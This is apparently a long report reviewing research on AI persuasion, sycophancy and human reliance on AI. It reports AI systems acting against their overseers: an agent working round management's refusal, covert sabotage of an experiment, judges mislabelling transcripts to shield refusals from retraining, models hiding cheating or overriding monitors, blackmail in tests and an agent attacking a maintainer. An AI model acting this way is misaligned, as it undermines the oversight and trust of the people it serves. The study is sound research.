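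Atlas gave Jenny evidence she would not have found alone, kept her informed of how outsiders were relying on the result, and warned her that the files might soon disappear. It also told her several times that she did not have to act and was open about the risks. When she decided to post a question in a channel that other companies could read, Atlas helped her word it so she would not look like a whistleblower. Most of these steps would seem reasonable coming from a colleague. Together they got a hesitant person to do what Atlas could not do itself, after management had refused permission. But Atlas was trying to correct a safety claim, and nobody became more dependent on it.

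In another scenario, a research agent objected to an experiment on an AI model. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and concealed it in 11 of them. Ten of the other eleven models never interfered secretly in 200 runs, and the remaining one did so once, although most of the eleven often interfered openly. Gemini sabotaged the work secretly in 7 of the 12 runs in which it remarked that the scenario might be a test, and in 4 of the 8 in which it did not. A strategic saboteur should be more careful when it suspects a test, but with so few runs, this is only weak evidence against a simple strategic explanation.

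A cleaner experiment by Lynch and colleagues used AI models as judges. Each judge read a transcript in which another model had refused an order, such as helping with mass surveillance, and had to record whether that model had complied. The correct answer was always no. In one version, the judge was told that developers would use transcripts marked "non-compliant" to train such refusals away. In the reversed version, developers would train against transcripts marked "compliant", so an honest answer would help preserve the refusals. Everything else stayed the same, and each judge made 90 judgements in each version.

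When judging transcripts in which Claude refused, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong answer 86 percent of the time if an honest answer would have removed the refusals, and 17 percent of the time if it would have preserved them. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 74 and 3 percent. Models from other companies mostly changed their answers far less, but all the transcripts showed Claude refusing on grounds that Claude models tend to care about. A stricter definition of compliance cut Mythos Preview's errors to 7 percent, largely because it then declined to answer. Several Claude judges still gave some false labels when the researchers explicitly allowed them to decline.

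So a present-day model can skew a judgement because of its consequences, as decision sabotage requires. The judges were protecting refusals that many people would admire, and there is no evidence that they would do the same to protect a vendor's contract. But the ministry could test its own tool the same way, by varying whether the contract was at stake.

None of these results shows that a model has a standing aim, meaning one it carries from task to task. The scenarios supplied the motive, the obstacle and the means, and the researchers kept adjusting them until something interesting happened, so they warn that the rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. Behaviour also varied more from run to run than one would expect from a model with a standing aim. In a scenario about a dishonest company founder, GPT-5.5 helped to hide a payment in some runs, refused in others, and in others leaked the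 founder's files to warn the victims.

Instructions can also give an AI system a goal. Anthropic's researchers found that Claude Opus 4.6 was more willing than earlier models to manipulate or deceive others when told to "single-mindedly optimize a narrow objective", according to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026). If a ministry told its AI system to get a policy adopted by any means necessary, the system might manipulate the ministry itself.

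Good behaviour in a staged test does not prove that a model would behave well outside it. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representation of being in a test, its blackmail rate in the original scenario rose from zero to about 7 percent. We would expect this from a model that behaves well in tests as part of a plan to act differently elsewhere, but a model could also have learned to behave well in tests without any such plan.

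### Training for approval

The effect of rewarding approval became public after OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people so heavily that the company began to withdraw it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because the users who tried the model seemed to like it and the company had no specific test for sycophancy.

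This fits training on approval better than a hidden goal. Millions of people saw the flattery, which appeared after a change in what training rewarded and went away when OpenAI restored the earlier version. But the developer's interest and selection also contributed, because OpenAI considered users' preferences when deciding what to release, which could favor flattery even if nobody wanted it. OpenAI could withdraw the model quickly because the flattery was ridiculous. A model that did a little too much for its users might have passed the same tests and stayed, especially since Anthropic's researchers have found that users tend to approve of conversations with the potential to disempower them. Some users campaigned successfully for GPT-4o's return after OpenAI replaced it.

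Selection through the market alone could be much slower. Suppose that one in a hundred models in use encourages reliance, and that the ratio of such models to the rest grows by 5 percent with each round of upgrades. They would need about 94 rounds to make up half the total. If the ratio grew by 50 percent, they would need about 11. A developer that tests two versions on its users and releases the more popular one makes the change in a single round, so the rule for choosing releases matters more than the gradual movement of customers between companies.

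### Training to please the grader

Training may also teach a model to work out what its grader wants, which is a more general habit than flattery. Højmark and colleagues (2026) tested for this at Apollo Research and OpenAI in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. They then taught each version that its grader wanted one thing while its users or developers wanted another, because without such a conflict an observer cannot tell whose wishes a model is following. Versions from later in training sided more with the grader.

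A model like this would encourage dependence only if its graders rewarded that. If they preferred answers that taught people to do things themselves, the same tendency would lead it to encourage independence.

Reward-seeking complicates the test of whether a model behaves differently when unobserved. Mowshowitz describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to seek reward on whatever task it had. The model cheated less when the task looked like a test for cheating, apparently because not cheating was then the way to succeed. When the researchers told it that they would check for cheating, it often tried to hide what it had done or to override its monitor. When nothing suggested that it was being graded, it still seemed fairly well aligned. So a model may hide things from its overseers only to score well on its current task. If officials caught the briefing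 tool hiding an error, that alone would not show that it was planning to make the ministry dependent.

Training could also give a model a goal more directly, by rewarding it for seeking power, resources or influence. Anthropic has begun to check for this by having a Claude model examine its training tasks and flag any that do so. Mowshowitz approves, but points out that the check assumes the model being trained will solve each task in the intended way. A task that looks harmless but has a loophole could still teach the model to get round whoever is in charge.

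### Advice that favours AI

If AI systems encouraged dependence, one might expect them to recommend AI. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked models a range of advice-seeking questions and counted how often the answers recommended AI-related options. The models did so disproportionately, and proprietary models did so almost every time. The researchers also asked for salary estimates for AI jobs and closely matched jobs outside AI. The models overestimated salaries more for the AI jobs, and among proprietary models the difference was about 10 percentage points.

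In the third experiment, they examined the internal representations of models whose weights are public. Among academic fields, "artificial intelligence" lay closest to generic phrases about fields of study, whether positive, negative or neutral. This suggests a more ordinary explanation than any of the four drivers. Recent writing mentions AI so often that it may be the first subject to come up when a model has to name a field, an investment or a career. A model that was promoting AI on purpose would have little reason to associate it equally with negative descriptions.

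The larger bias in proprietary models would fit a commercial motive, but these models also differ from open ones in size and training. A better test would be to check whether each company's model prefers that company's products. Researchers testing for a strategic goal would have to vary whether the model appeared to be under observation and whether its advice could affect its own future.

The bias would matter to the ministry whatever its cause. If officials ask the tool how to clear a backlog of pensioners' letters, and it ranks more software above more staff because software is the answer it produces more readily, they may buy the software. To check for bias, they could ask again and offer three options with the same price and record of results: the vendor's product, a rival's product and six new clerks. If the tool ranks both AI products above the clerks, it has a general bias toward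 AI. If it ranks only its own vendor's product above them, the officials should ask to see the vendor's instructions to the tool.

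## How well AI systems persuade people

A biased recommendation matters only if it changes what people think or do. Researchers usually test this by asking people for an opinion, having them chat with a model instructed to change it, and asking again. A control group chats about something neutral or doesn't chat at all, so the difference between the groups is the effect of the persuasion.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest project of this kind, in which 76,977 adults in the UK discussed politics with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. A conversation of about nine minutes moved their ratings by an average of 9.4 points compared with the control group. Conversations were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model.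 A month later, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

Opinions about presidential candidates were harder to move, at least in the US. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) assigned voters in three countries to chatbots that argued for rival candidates. Two months before the 2024 US election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris's policies moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). The researchers also reported shifts of about 10 points in Canada and Poland, and found that about a third of the American effect remained after 41 days. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the American result was "not a huge effect" but larger than one would expect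 from campaign advertisements. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so they may have been more guarded or more attentive than ordinary users.

Older studies suggest that AI and people persuade about equally well. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled direct comparisons and found almost no difference. But Tadepalli (2026) notes in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the results varied widely with the model, the topic and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message.

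Newer models do better in live conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, matched them against ordinary people, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win £1,000, but AI still moved people 4.6 points further than they did. It moved people 5.9 points further than the canvassers did and 8.2 further than the ordinary people did. Five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders.

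Changing someone's opinion is different from getting them to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which models asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. The share who signed was 12.8 percentage points higher than in the control group in one experiment and 19.7 points higher in the other. The approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Opinions shifted mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. An AI adviser might therefore have more influence by getting a minister to act on an existing inclination than by changing the minister's mind. But signing a petition takes only a minute, and a minister's decision may be much harder to obtain.

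### Facts, training and personal data

In the contest with the debaters, AI replied almost instantly with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

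Other experiments also suggest that the volume of facts matters. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that models instructed to use facts and evidence were 27 percent more persuasive than models instructed simply to be as persuasive as possible. In Canada, Lin and colleagues found that a chatbot supporting Pierre Poilievre raised the share of people intending to vote for him by 7.2 percentage points, while a version instructed to avoid facts raised it by only 2.5 points.

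When models made more claims, the claims were often less accurate. In the 2025 experiments, 62 percent of the claims made by one version of GPT-4o were accurate when its instructions emphasised information, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. When the researchers told another model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The errors may therefore be a by-product of making so many claims, rather than something that helps to persuade people.

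People are bad at noticing these errors. In the 2026 contest, whether listeners felt that a persuader had made things up had almost no relation to the share of the persuader's claims that were false. Making more claims than anyone has time to check comes close to manipulation, even if no one meant to deceive.

Training can make a model more persuasive without making it larger. The 2025 project trained a second model to predict which of a dozen possible replies would change a person's mind most, and then used that reply. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, which matched a version of GPT-4o. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart, slightly more than the researchers would expect from using a hundred times as much computing power. A ministry that checks its briefing tool therefore cannot assume that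 a version it receives a few months later will be equally persuasive.

The evidence on personal data is mixed. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi and Gallotti, 2025), 900 people debated either GPT-4 or another person, and some opponents received personal details such as the participant's demographic background. GPT-4 with personal details was more persuasive than human opponents 64.4 percent of the time, excluding cases where they were equally persuasive. This figure is not the share of people who changed their minds. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, found no significant advantage for GPT-4 without those details.

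Larger experiments found much less benefit from personalization. In the 2025 project, personal data added only 0.4 points on average, and *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* found no clear gain from tailoring messages. These results deserve more weight than Salvi's, because that experiment divided 900 people among 12 conditions and its estimate was very imprecise. But all these studies used fairly little information about strangers. A tool with records of how one minister has reacted to hundreds of briefings would have much more information about that minister.

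### What a few points can change

An average shift of 10 points can mean that everyone moves a little or that a few people move a lot. Someone who goes from 45 to 55 has changed sides, while someone who goes from 20 to 30 is still opposed. In the contest with human experts, 48 percent of people who began by opposing a policy supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent of those who talked to a human, depending on the type of persuader.

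In an election, the number of conversations matters as much as their effect. Suppose a million people vote and one candidate leads by 10,000 votes. The other candidate needs slightly more than 5,000 people to switch. In the American experiment, talking to the pro-Harris chatbot raised the share of people intending to vote for Harris by about two percentage points. If every new supporter switched from the other candidate, a campaign would need about 250,000 such conversations, enough to reach a quarter of voters. If only a third of the effect lasted until polling day, it would need 750,000.

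Few voters would volunteer for these conversations, but a company with millions of users might slip its arguments into chats about other subjects. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this with their own chatbot. They gave 3,160 Americans four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot argued against one group's views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever it could do so naturally. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month moved about one percentage point in the intended direction, which could easily be chance. In another group, a single openly persuasive conversation moved support by 21 points.

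The covert chatbot had few opportunities to make its argument. Four in ten people in its group never encountered the argument, even though the researchers had added features to encourage conversations about economics. But this doesn't fully explain the weak effect. People whose usual conversations gave the chatbot the most openings heard the argument more than twice as often as those whose conversations gave it the fewest, yet their views shifted no more. A passing remark is probably much less persuasive than a long argument. Even this restrained approach made people rate the chatbot as more biased and left them less willing to keep using it.

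If the one-point effect were real and every voter used the same chatbot, it would move 10,000 votes in a million, enough to overturn the lead in the example. Velez and colleagues accept that an effect this small could matter in a close election. They expect a smaller effect on a more polarised issue.

### The limits of mass persuasion

In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that AI would be capable of "superhuman persuasion" well before it had superhuman general intelligence. Tadepalli, who cites this prediction, argues that the experiments seem to support it, but that there is no evidence of such persuasion outside them, even though every political campaign and intelligence agency can use the technology.

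The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people judge a message by whether it fits what they already believe and whether its source is competent and shares their interests. Most propaganda and advertising therefore changes few minds, and appears to succeed mainly where people already agree with it. A chatbot can produce more arguments, but it cannot make people trust it or want to listen.

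Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, considers getting people's attention harder than persuading them. Simon cites an estimate that persuading one voter with a language model costs between $48 and $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. That saving would be worthwhile for a campaign but would hardly transform politics. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also gives more weight to the lack of visible effects than to the experiments, and guesses that AI is overall more persuasive than an average person but less persuasive than an average professional.

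These arguments apply much less well to a trusted adviser. The ministry's briefing tool already has the minister's attention, because the minister requested its briefings and reads them every morning. The tool may also have been right for years. On Mercier's account, a good record is a sensible reason to trust a source, so even a minister who isn't gullible could accept a bad recommendation from it.

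### From survey participants to ministers

None of these experiments tested ministers, senior officials or chief executives, so their results are only indirect evidence about such people.

Knowing about an issue offers some protection. In the contest with human persuaders, AI's advantage was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little and 5.4 points among those who knew more. But ministers must decide many things outside their expertise. A minister who has spent twenty years on pensions may have no opinion about flood pumps, and would then depend on the briefing for both the facts and their first impression of the issue.

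High stakes give people more reason to check what they are told. Participants in the donation experiment were deciding what to do with £1, while a minister who buys the wrong flood pumps may have to explain it to parliament. Ministers also usually hear from several advisers, whereas participants heard one side from one persuader. This protection can weaken once other departments write their papers to suit the ministry's tool, because the minister may then hear the same view from several sources.

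Long relationships could make AI more persuasive, but the evidence is limited. In the eight-week experiment, people who had trusted the chatbot beforehand were persuaded somewhat more than those who had not, though the difference could be chance. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect built up. By contrast, *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)* reports that repeated exposure to similarly biased content can shift opinions more and more. Its experiments used simulations of online services such as Twitter and Alexa, so they also provide little evidence about an adviser whom someone has consulted for years.

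People may also challenge an AI less than they would a colleague. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which every participant talked to a language model, but some believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people thought an AI's position was fixed, so they saw little point in arguing. Tomaino's example is whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, and a minister would presumably argue harder over a budget. Still, officials who accept an AI tool's ranking because they expect it to repeat the same answer would be making the same mistake.

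A two-page briefing has little room for the rapid stream of claims that helped AI beat the debaters, but the tool that writes it can influence the minister by selecting which facts to include. The persuasion experiments mostly tested arguments about opinions people already held, so they provide little evidence about how much an AI system can influence people by omitting facts.

For an official who consults a model daily, a small push would matter mainly in close decisions. Suppose a minister makes 200 decisions a year and would rate the two best options within two points of each other in ten of them. A two-point push towards the second-best option could reverse those ten decisions but not the other 190. If the push always favoured the same side, the effects could accumulate.

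### Attempts outside the laboratory

In May 2025 Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and users quickly noticed. The episode shows that a chatbot can easily spread a political message to many people, but is hard to use discreetly for this when the message has nothing to do with the question.

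In a covert experiment, researchers from the University of Zurich used GPT-4o to write comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. According to Linch, the AI accounts ranked around the 98th percentile of users at changing people's minds. They also posed as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, among others. The experiment was closer to real deception than most laboratory studies, but the audience had come to the forum to hear opposing arguments, so the accounts didn't have to work to get their attention.

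In February 2026 an AI agent tried to pressure Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the charting software Matplotlib who had rejected code it submitted. The agent published a blog post that accused Shambaugh of gatekeeping and speculated about Shambaugh's motives. The post attacked Shambaugh's reputation rather than arguing for the code, and the maintainers still did not accept the contribution. The case shows that an agent can respond to a refusal by attacking the person responsible. It is weak evidence that the agent had a lasting aim, partly because outsiders cannot easily tell how much its anonymous operator's instructions contributed.

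A dependent organisation might find such pressure harder to resist than Shambaugh did, because he could reject the code and keep using Matplotlib. An official who objects to the ministry's tool might have to explain who would write the briefings instead.

### What developers test and what the EU forbids

Developers first tested how persuasive their models' written arguments were. In an early Anthropic test, Claude 3 was about as persuasive as people. OpenAI asked contractors to compare its models' arguments with posts from r/ChangeMyView, and GPT-4o scored at about the 78th percentile, according to Linch. The same model ranked much higher in the Zurich experiment, which suggests that controlled tests can understate what a model can do, especially if it is allowed to lie about who it is. But the comparison is only suggestive, because OpenAI's contractors judged arguments, while the Zurich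 experiment measured whether forum users changed their minds.

Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025. A model reaches it if someone could misuse the model to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview's ability to support influence campaigns. Both efforts mainly concern people who use a model to influence others. A model that is poor at running a campaign could still slant the advice it gives its own user.

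The EU's AI Act has prohibited some forms of manipulation since February 2025. The ban covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It applies only if the techniques materially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. Developers who sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI must also assess the risk of harmful manipulation from their most advanced models. The code lists this risk alongside loss of control, cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction.

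The ban would be hard to apply to the ministry's tool. Someone would have to show that the tool used a forbidden technique, that the minister would otherwise have decided differently, and that the decision was likely to cause significant harm. A briefing that contains only true but carefully chosen facts might not fall under the ban.

Checking the advice itself may be easier. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so auditors can ask the same questions over time and look for changes. Outsiders cannot do this with a ministry's private tool, but the ministry could keep a set of old papers, run them through the tool after every update, and ask officials who do not use the tool to look for facts that have disappeared.

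## How people come to rely on AI systems

An AI tool can influence people without persuading them if they no longer check its work. They usually have a sensible reason to stop. Suppose a ministry official checks AI summaries against the original papers. Each check takes 20 minutes and one summary in fifty contains a serious error, so the official spends an average of nearly 17 hours checking for each serious error found.

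With results that good, the official starts checking only one summary in ten. This saves three hours a day, but the official now finds an error only about once every ten weeks. If an update doubled the tool's error rate, the official might not notice for months.

Officials who read fewer papers also get less practice. After a year or two, the official knows the pension files less well and no longer notices at once when a figure looks wrong. If they now miss half the errors in the summaries they check, they find one only every twenty weeks, and the tool seems twice as reliable as before. Going back to the old way of working would now mean relearning the files while the work piled up. This can happen even if the tool has not become any worse, and each decision that led to it was reasonable.

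Reliance on an AI system can begin as convenience. An official who uses AI to write a briefing may at first be able to write it alone, though it would take all day. If they lose the skill, they won't be able to write it even with a full day. Someone emotionally attached to a chatbot may keep all their skills and still find it painful to stop using it. Someone who treats an AI as an authority may reach the right answer alone, then drop it because the AI disagrees. Practice would help the official regain the skill, but it would do little for the person who defers to the AI.

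### Practice and lost skill

People who use an AI assistant for only 15 minutes can then do worse without it than people who never had it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) asked people to solve fraction problems and gave some of them an AI assistant that already had the answers. After 11 or 12 problems, they removed the assistant without warning and set three more. In the larger of the two fraction experiments, people who had been given the assistant solved 71 percent of these final problems, compared with 77 percent for those who had worked alone. The gap was much bigger in the smaller experiment, but the rules for excluding participants may have inflated it.

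The loss was concentrated among people who said they had mostly asked the assistant for answers. They solved 65 percent of the final problems and skipped more of them. People who had asked for hints did about as well as those who had worked alone. People chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for answers may have been less motivated from the start, although the groups had done about equally well on a pretest. Nobody's pay depended on solving the problems, and people might try harder when more is at stake.

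*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) found a similar pattern with logic puzzles. People asked for AI help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked for it did worse after the researchers took it away. Their results with AI were also better than what they could achieve alone. A manager who judged officials by their AI-assisted briefings could similarly overestimate how well they would do without AI.

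AI help does not always have this effect. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people tried to find the cause of a problem with or without AI, then answered questions about it unaided. Those who had used AI did not do detectably worse, and less educated participants did slightly better after using it. But the questions were about the task they had just finished, so the experiment tested what they had learned about that task rather than whether they could do the next one.

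Even experienced professionals may lose skills when they use AI. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres introduced an AI system that detects possible growths during the examination, but still did some examinations without it. According to Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, the 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found adenomas in 28.4 percent of examinations in the three months before the system was introduced. In the three months after, they found adenomas in 22.4 percent of the examinations they did without AI.

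That is a fall of about a fifth, but AI may not have caused all of it. The researchers adjusted for the differences they knew about between patients in the two periods, but Zhou suspects that others remain. The study also did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which can affect how much they find.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 29.7 percent of examinations before the period and 30.0 percent after it. The rate fell for six of the doctors, rose for five and stayed about the same for two.

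Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when the researchers measured their unassisted work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The loss of skill may therefore fade after doctors stop using AI. The experienced Norwegian doctors may also have been less at risk of losing skill, because AI made no clear difference to their results even while they used it, which suggests that they never relied on it much.

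A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues also found no decline in doctors' performance in unassisted examinations, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this reassuring, but notes that the study covered a single centre and that its team included developers of the AI system. If skills fade while people use AI and return after they stop, the ministry's officials would perform worst at the start of an unexpected outage.

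### Attachment, and apps that make it harder to leave

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports a four-week trial in which researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text or one of two voice versions, and to talk about personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. Even after accounting for starting scores, they found that people who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the trial lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and spent less time with other people.

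The trial does not show that ChatGPT made anyone lonely. Participants decided how long to chat, and people who were becoming lonelier may have chatted more. Loneliness fell slightly on average, but because everyone used a chatbot, the season or something else could explain that. Most people also had little emotional dependence to begin with, averaging 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI's companion paper, reports that the researchers' preregistered questions compared voice with text and one kind of topic with another. On those questions, people who typed became more dependent than people who talked to either voice for the same amount of time, and among heavy users, discussing impersonal topics was associated with more emotional dependence than free conversation.

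Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, followed users of Character.AI, a service whose chatbots play characters, for about a year. Among the 439 people who answered both surveys, those who used it most intensively at the start later used it more for companionship and told it more about themselves. Heavier users at the end of the year spent less time with other people in person, and those who spent less time with others tended to have lower well-being. These links were weak, and the researchers measured all three things in the same survey, so some people may have turned to the chatbot because their social lives had already shrunk. About a quarter of the 439 had stopped using Character.AI by then, so evidently many users can stop.

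Some companion apps make it harder for users to end a conversation. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had a language model play a user who chatted with an app and then said goodbye, 200 times on each of six apps. Across five of the apps, 37 percent of the replies used guilt, curiosity or some other emotional pressure to make the user stay. The rate ranged from 13.5 percent for Chai to 59 percent for PolyBuzz. The sixth, Flourish, a wellness app from a public benefit corporation, never did this.

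De Freitas and colleagues then tried such replies on 1,161 adults. People stayed for an average of 16 seconds after an ordinary goodbye, but for 98 seconds when the chatbot replied that it wanted to say "one more thing". Curiosity explained this effect, while the more demanding messages made people angry enough to write back. Enjoyment explained neither response. In a sample of the conversations that continued, three-quarters of people told the chatbot again that they were leaving.

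Most of these apps earn more when people use them more, so their makers benefit from the pressure. The audit cannot show whether anyone planned it, since a model could also have learned such lines from fiction or from users' ratings. But chatting for another minute falls far short of dependence, and in another experiment the same tactics made people more inclined to stop using the app. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) also cites a trial in which 183 people spent 21 days either chatting with an AI companion or playing word games. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

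### Deference to AI

People can also defer to an AI without being fond of it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews studies in which doctors' accuracy fell sharply after an AI gave them wrong suggestions. Even doctors trained to use AI followed some of its mistakes. But the paper also describes a randomised trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74 percent. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent, so the doctors who had it did not just copy its answers. Sánchez considers the evidence too limited to show how large or lasting the harm is.

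Deference to an AI is harder to judge in personal decisions than in diagnosis, which has right answers. When someone asks an AI whether to leave their partner, only that person can say what they want from the relationship. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) searched for this kind of influence in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Both lead researchers worked at Anthropic.

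Under one definition, people are situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are false, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions go against their values. One example is a person deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI might lead this person to believe that the forest is only scrubland, pressure them into putting economic needs first when they don't really feel that way, or draft a public comment for them that misstates their position.

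Sharma and colleagues mainly measured disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation would have one of these effects, because a transcript rarely shows what someone truly values or what they do afterward. They graded each kind of potential as none, mild, moderate or severe.

| Kind of potential | Moderate | Severe | Most common form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI supports a questionable belief | The AI confirms a delusion or invents information | Flattering agreement |
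| Value judgement distortion | The user regularly asks the AI what is right or wrong | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to the AI | Verdicts on someone's character |
| Action distortion | The user hands over some significant decisions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | Complete scripts for the user to follow |

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe reality distortion potential, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. But at that rate, a chatbot that had 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases among them.

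The rates were much higher for personal subjects. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software development, which made up about 40 percent of all conversations. The 8 percent includes people who repeatedly asked what to do about a partner, as well as the much smaller number who had given up deciding for themselves.

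In these conversations, users usually asked for the influence and seldom objected to it. Some had Claude write their romantic messages, including emojis and advice on how many hours to wait before sending them. Others asked it whether to shower or eat first. In the reality distortion cases, users typically sought confirmation of a belief, received it and built on it, so the distortion often grew as the conversation continued. This pattern looks more like the sycophancy that comes from training on approval than like a model pursuing influence for its own ends.

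The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048 percent of conversations, users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of them. In another 0.018 percent, users had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted and then telling Claude "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret following advice may never tell the chatbot.

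### Higher ratings and a rising trend

Sharma and colleagues also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs up more often than average. So did conversations in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. Ratings were well below average when users had acted against their values, and many of those users had already begun to regret what they did.

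Users appeared to favour disempowering answers, so a company that trained directly on such ratings could end up rewarding them. Sharma and colleagues tested one safeguard, a preference model, which is a program that scores answers during training. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, generated several answers to each and used the preference model to select among them. Anthropic had trained this model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but using it did not much change the share of disempowering answers in either direction.

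In conversations that users rated, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, rising sharply around June 2025. Anthropic had released two new models shortly before, but the rates climbed over several months instead of jumping at the release. People may have grown more comfortable confiding in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

Better models alone could produce such a rise. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 rated conversations have disempowerment potential, and 300 others are complaints about simple failures. If a new model avoids those failures and the complaints disappear, the share with disempowerment potential rises from 5 percent to about 7 percent, although nobody has become more reliant. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the trend to any single cause.

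The study covers only one company's chatbot, and other models and their users may behave differently. It also judges each conversation separately, so someone who opened a new chat every morning to ask for one small decision could become very reliant over a year without any conversation looking worse than mild. The grades are approximate. An AI model assigned them on a four-level scale, and in more than 95 percent of the cases the researchers checked, its grade was within one level of a human's, which still allows a mild case to count as moderate.

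### Calculators, maps and doctors

People have long relied on things they could not replace, usually without harm. Few people who use a calculator can still do long division quickly, and most drivers would struggle without a map. Patients take medicines they could not have chosen for themselves. If AI is another tool of this kind, better results are worth losing a few skills.

Sharma and colleagues largely accept this. For example, they do not consider someone disempowered if they can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. In their view, losing a skill disempowers people only if they needed it to see the world accurately, to sense what matters to them or to act on their values. They also do not regard deference as harmful in itself, since children rightly defer to their parents.

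A doctor controls access to medicines and shapes what patients understand about their own health, so every consultation could disempower the patient. Doctors must therefore undergo substantial training in ethics, including respect for patients' autonomy. Patients can also ask another doctor. Whether it is safe to rely on an AI adviser in the same way depends on whether its users have similar protections.

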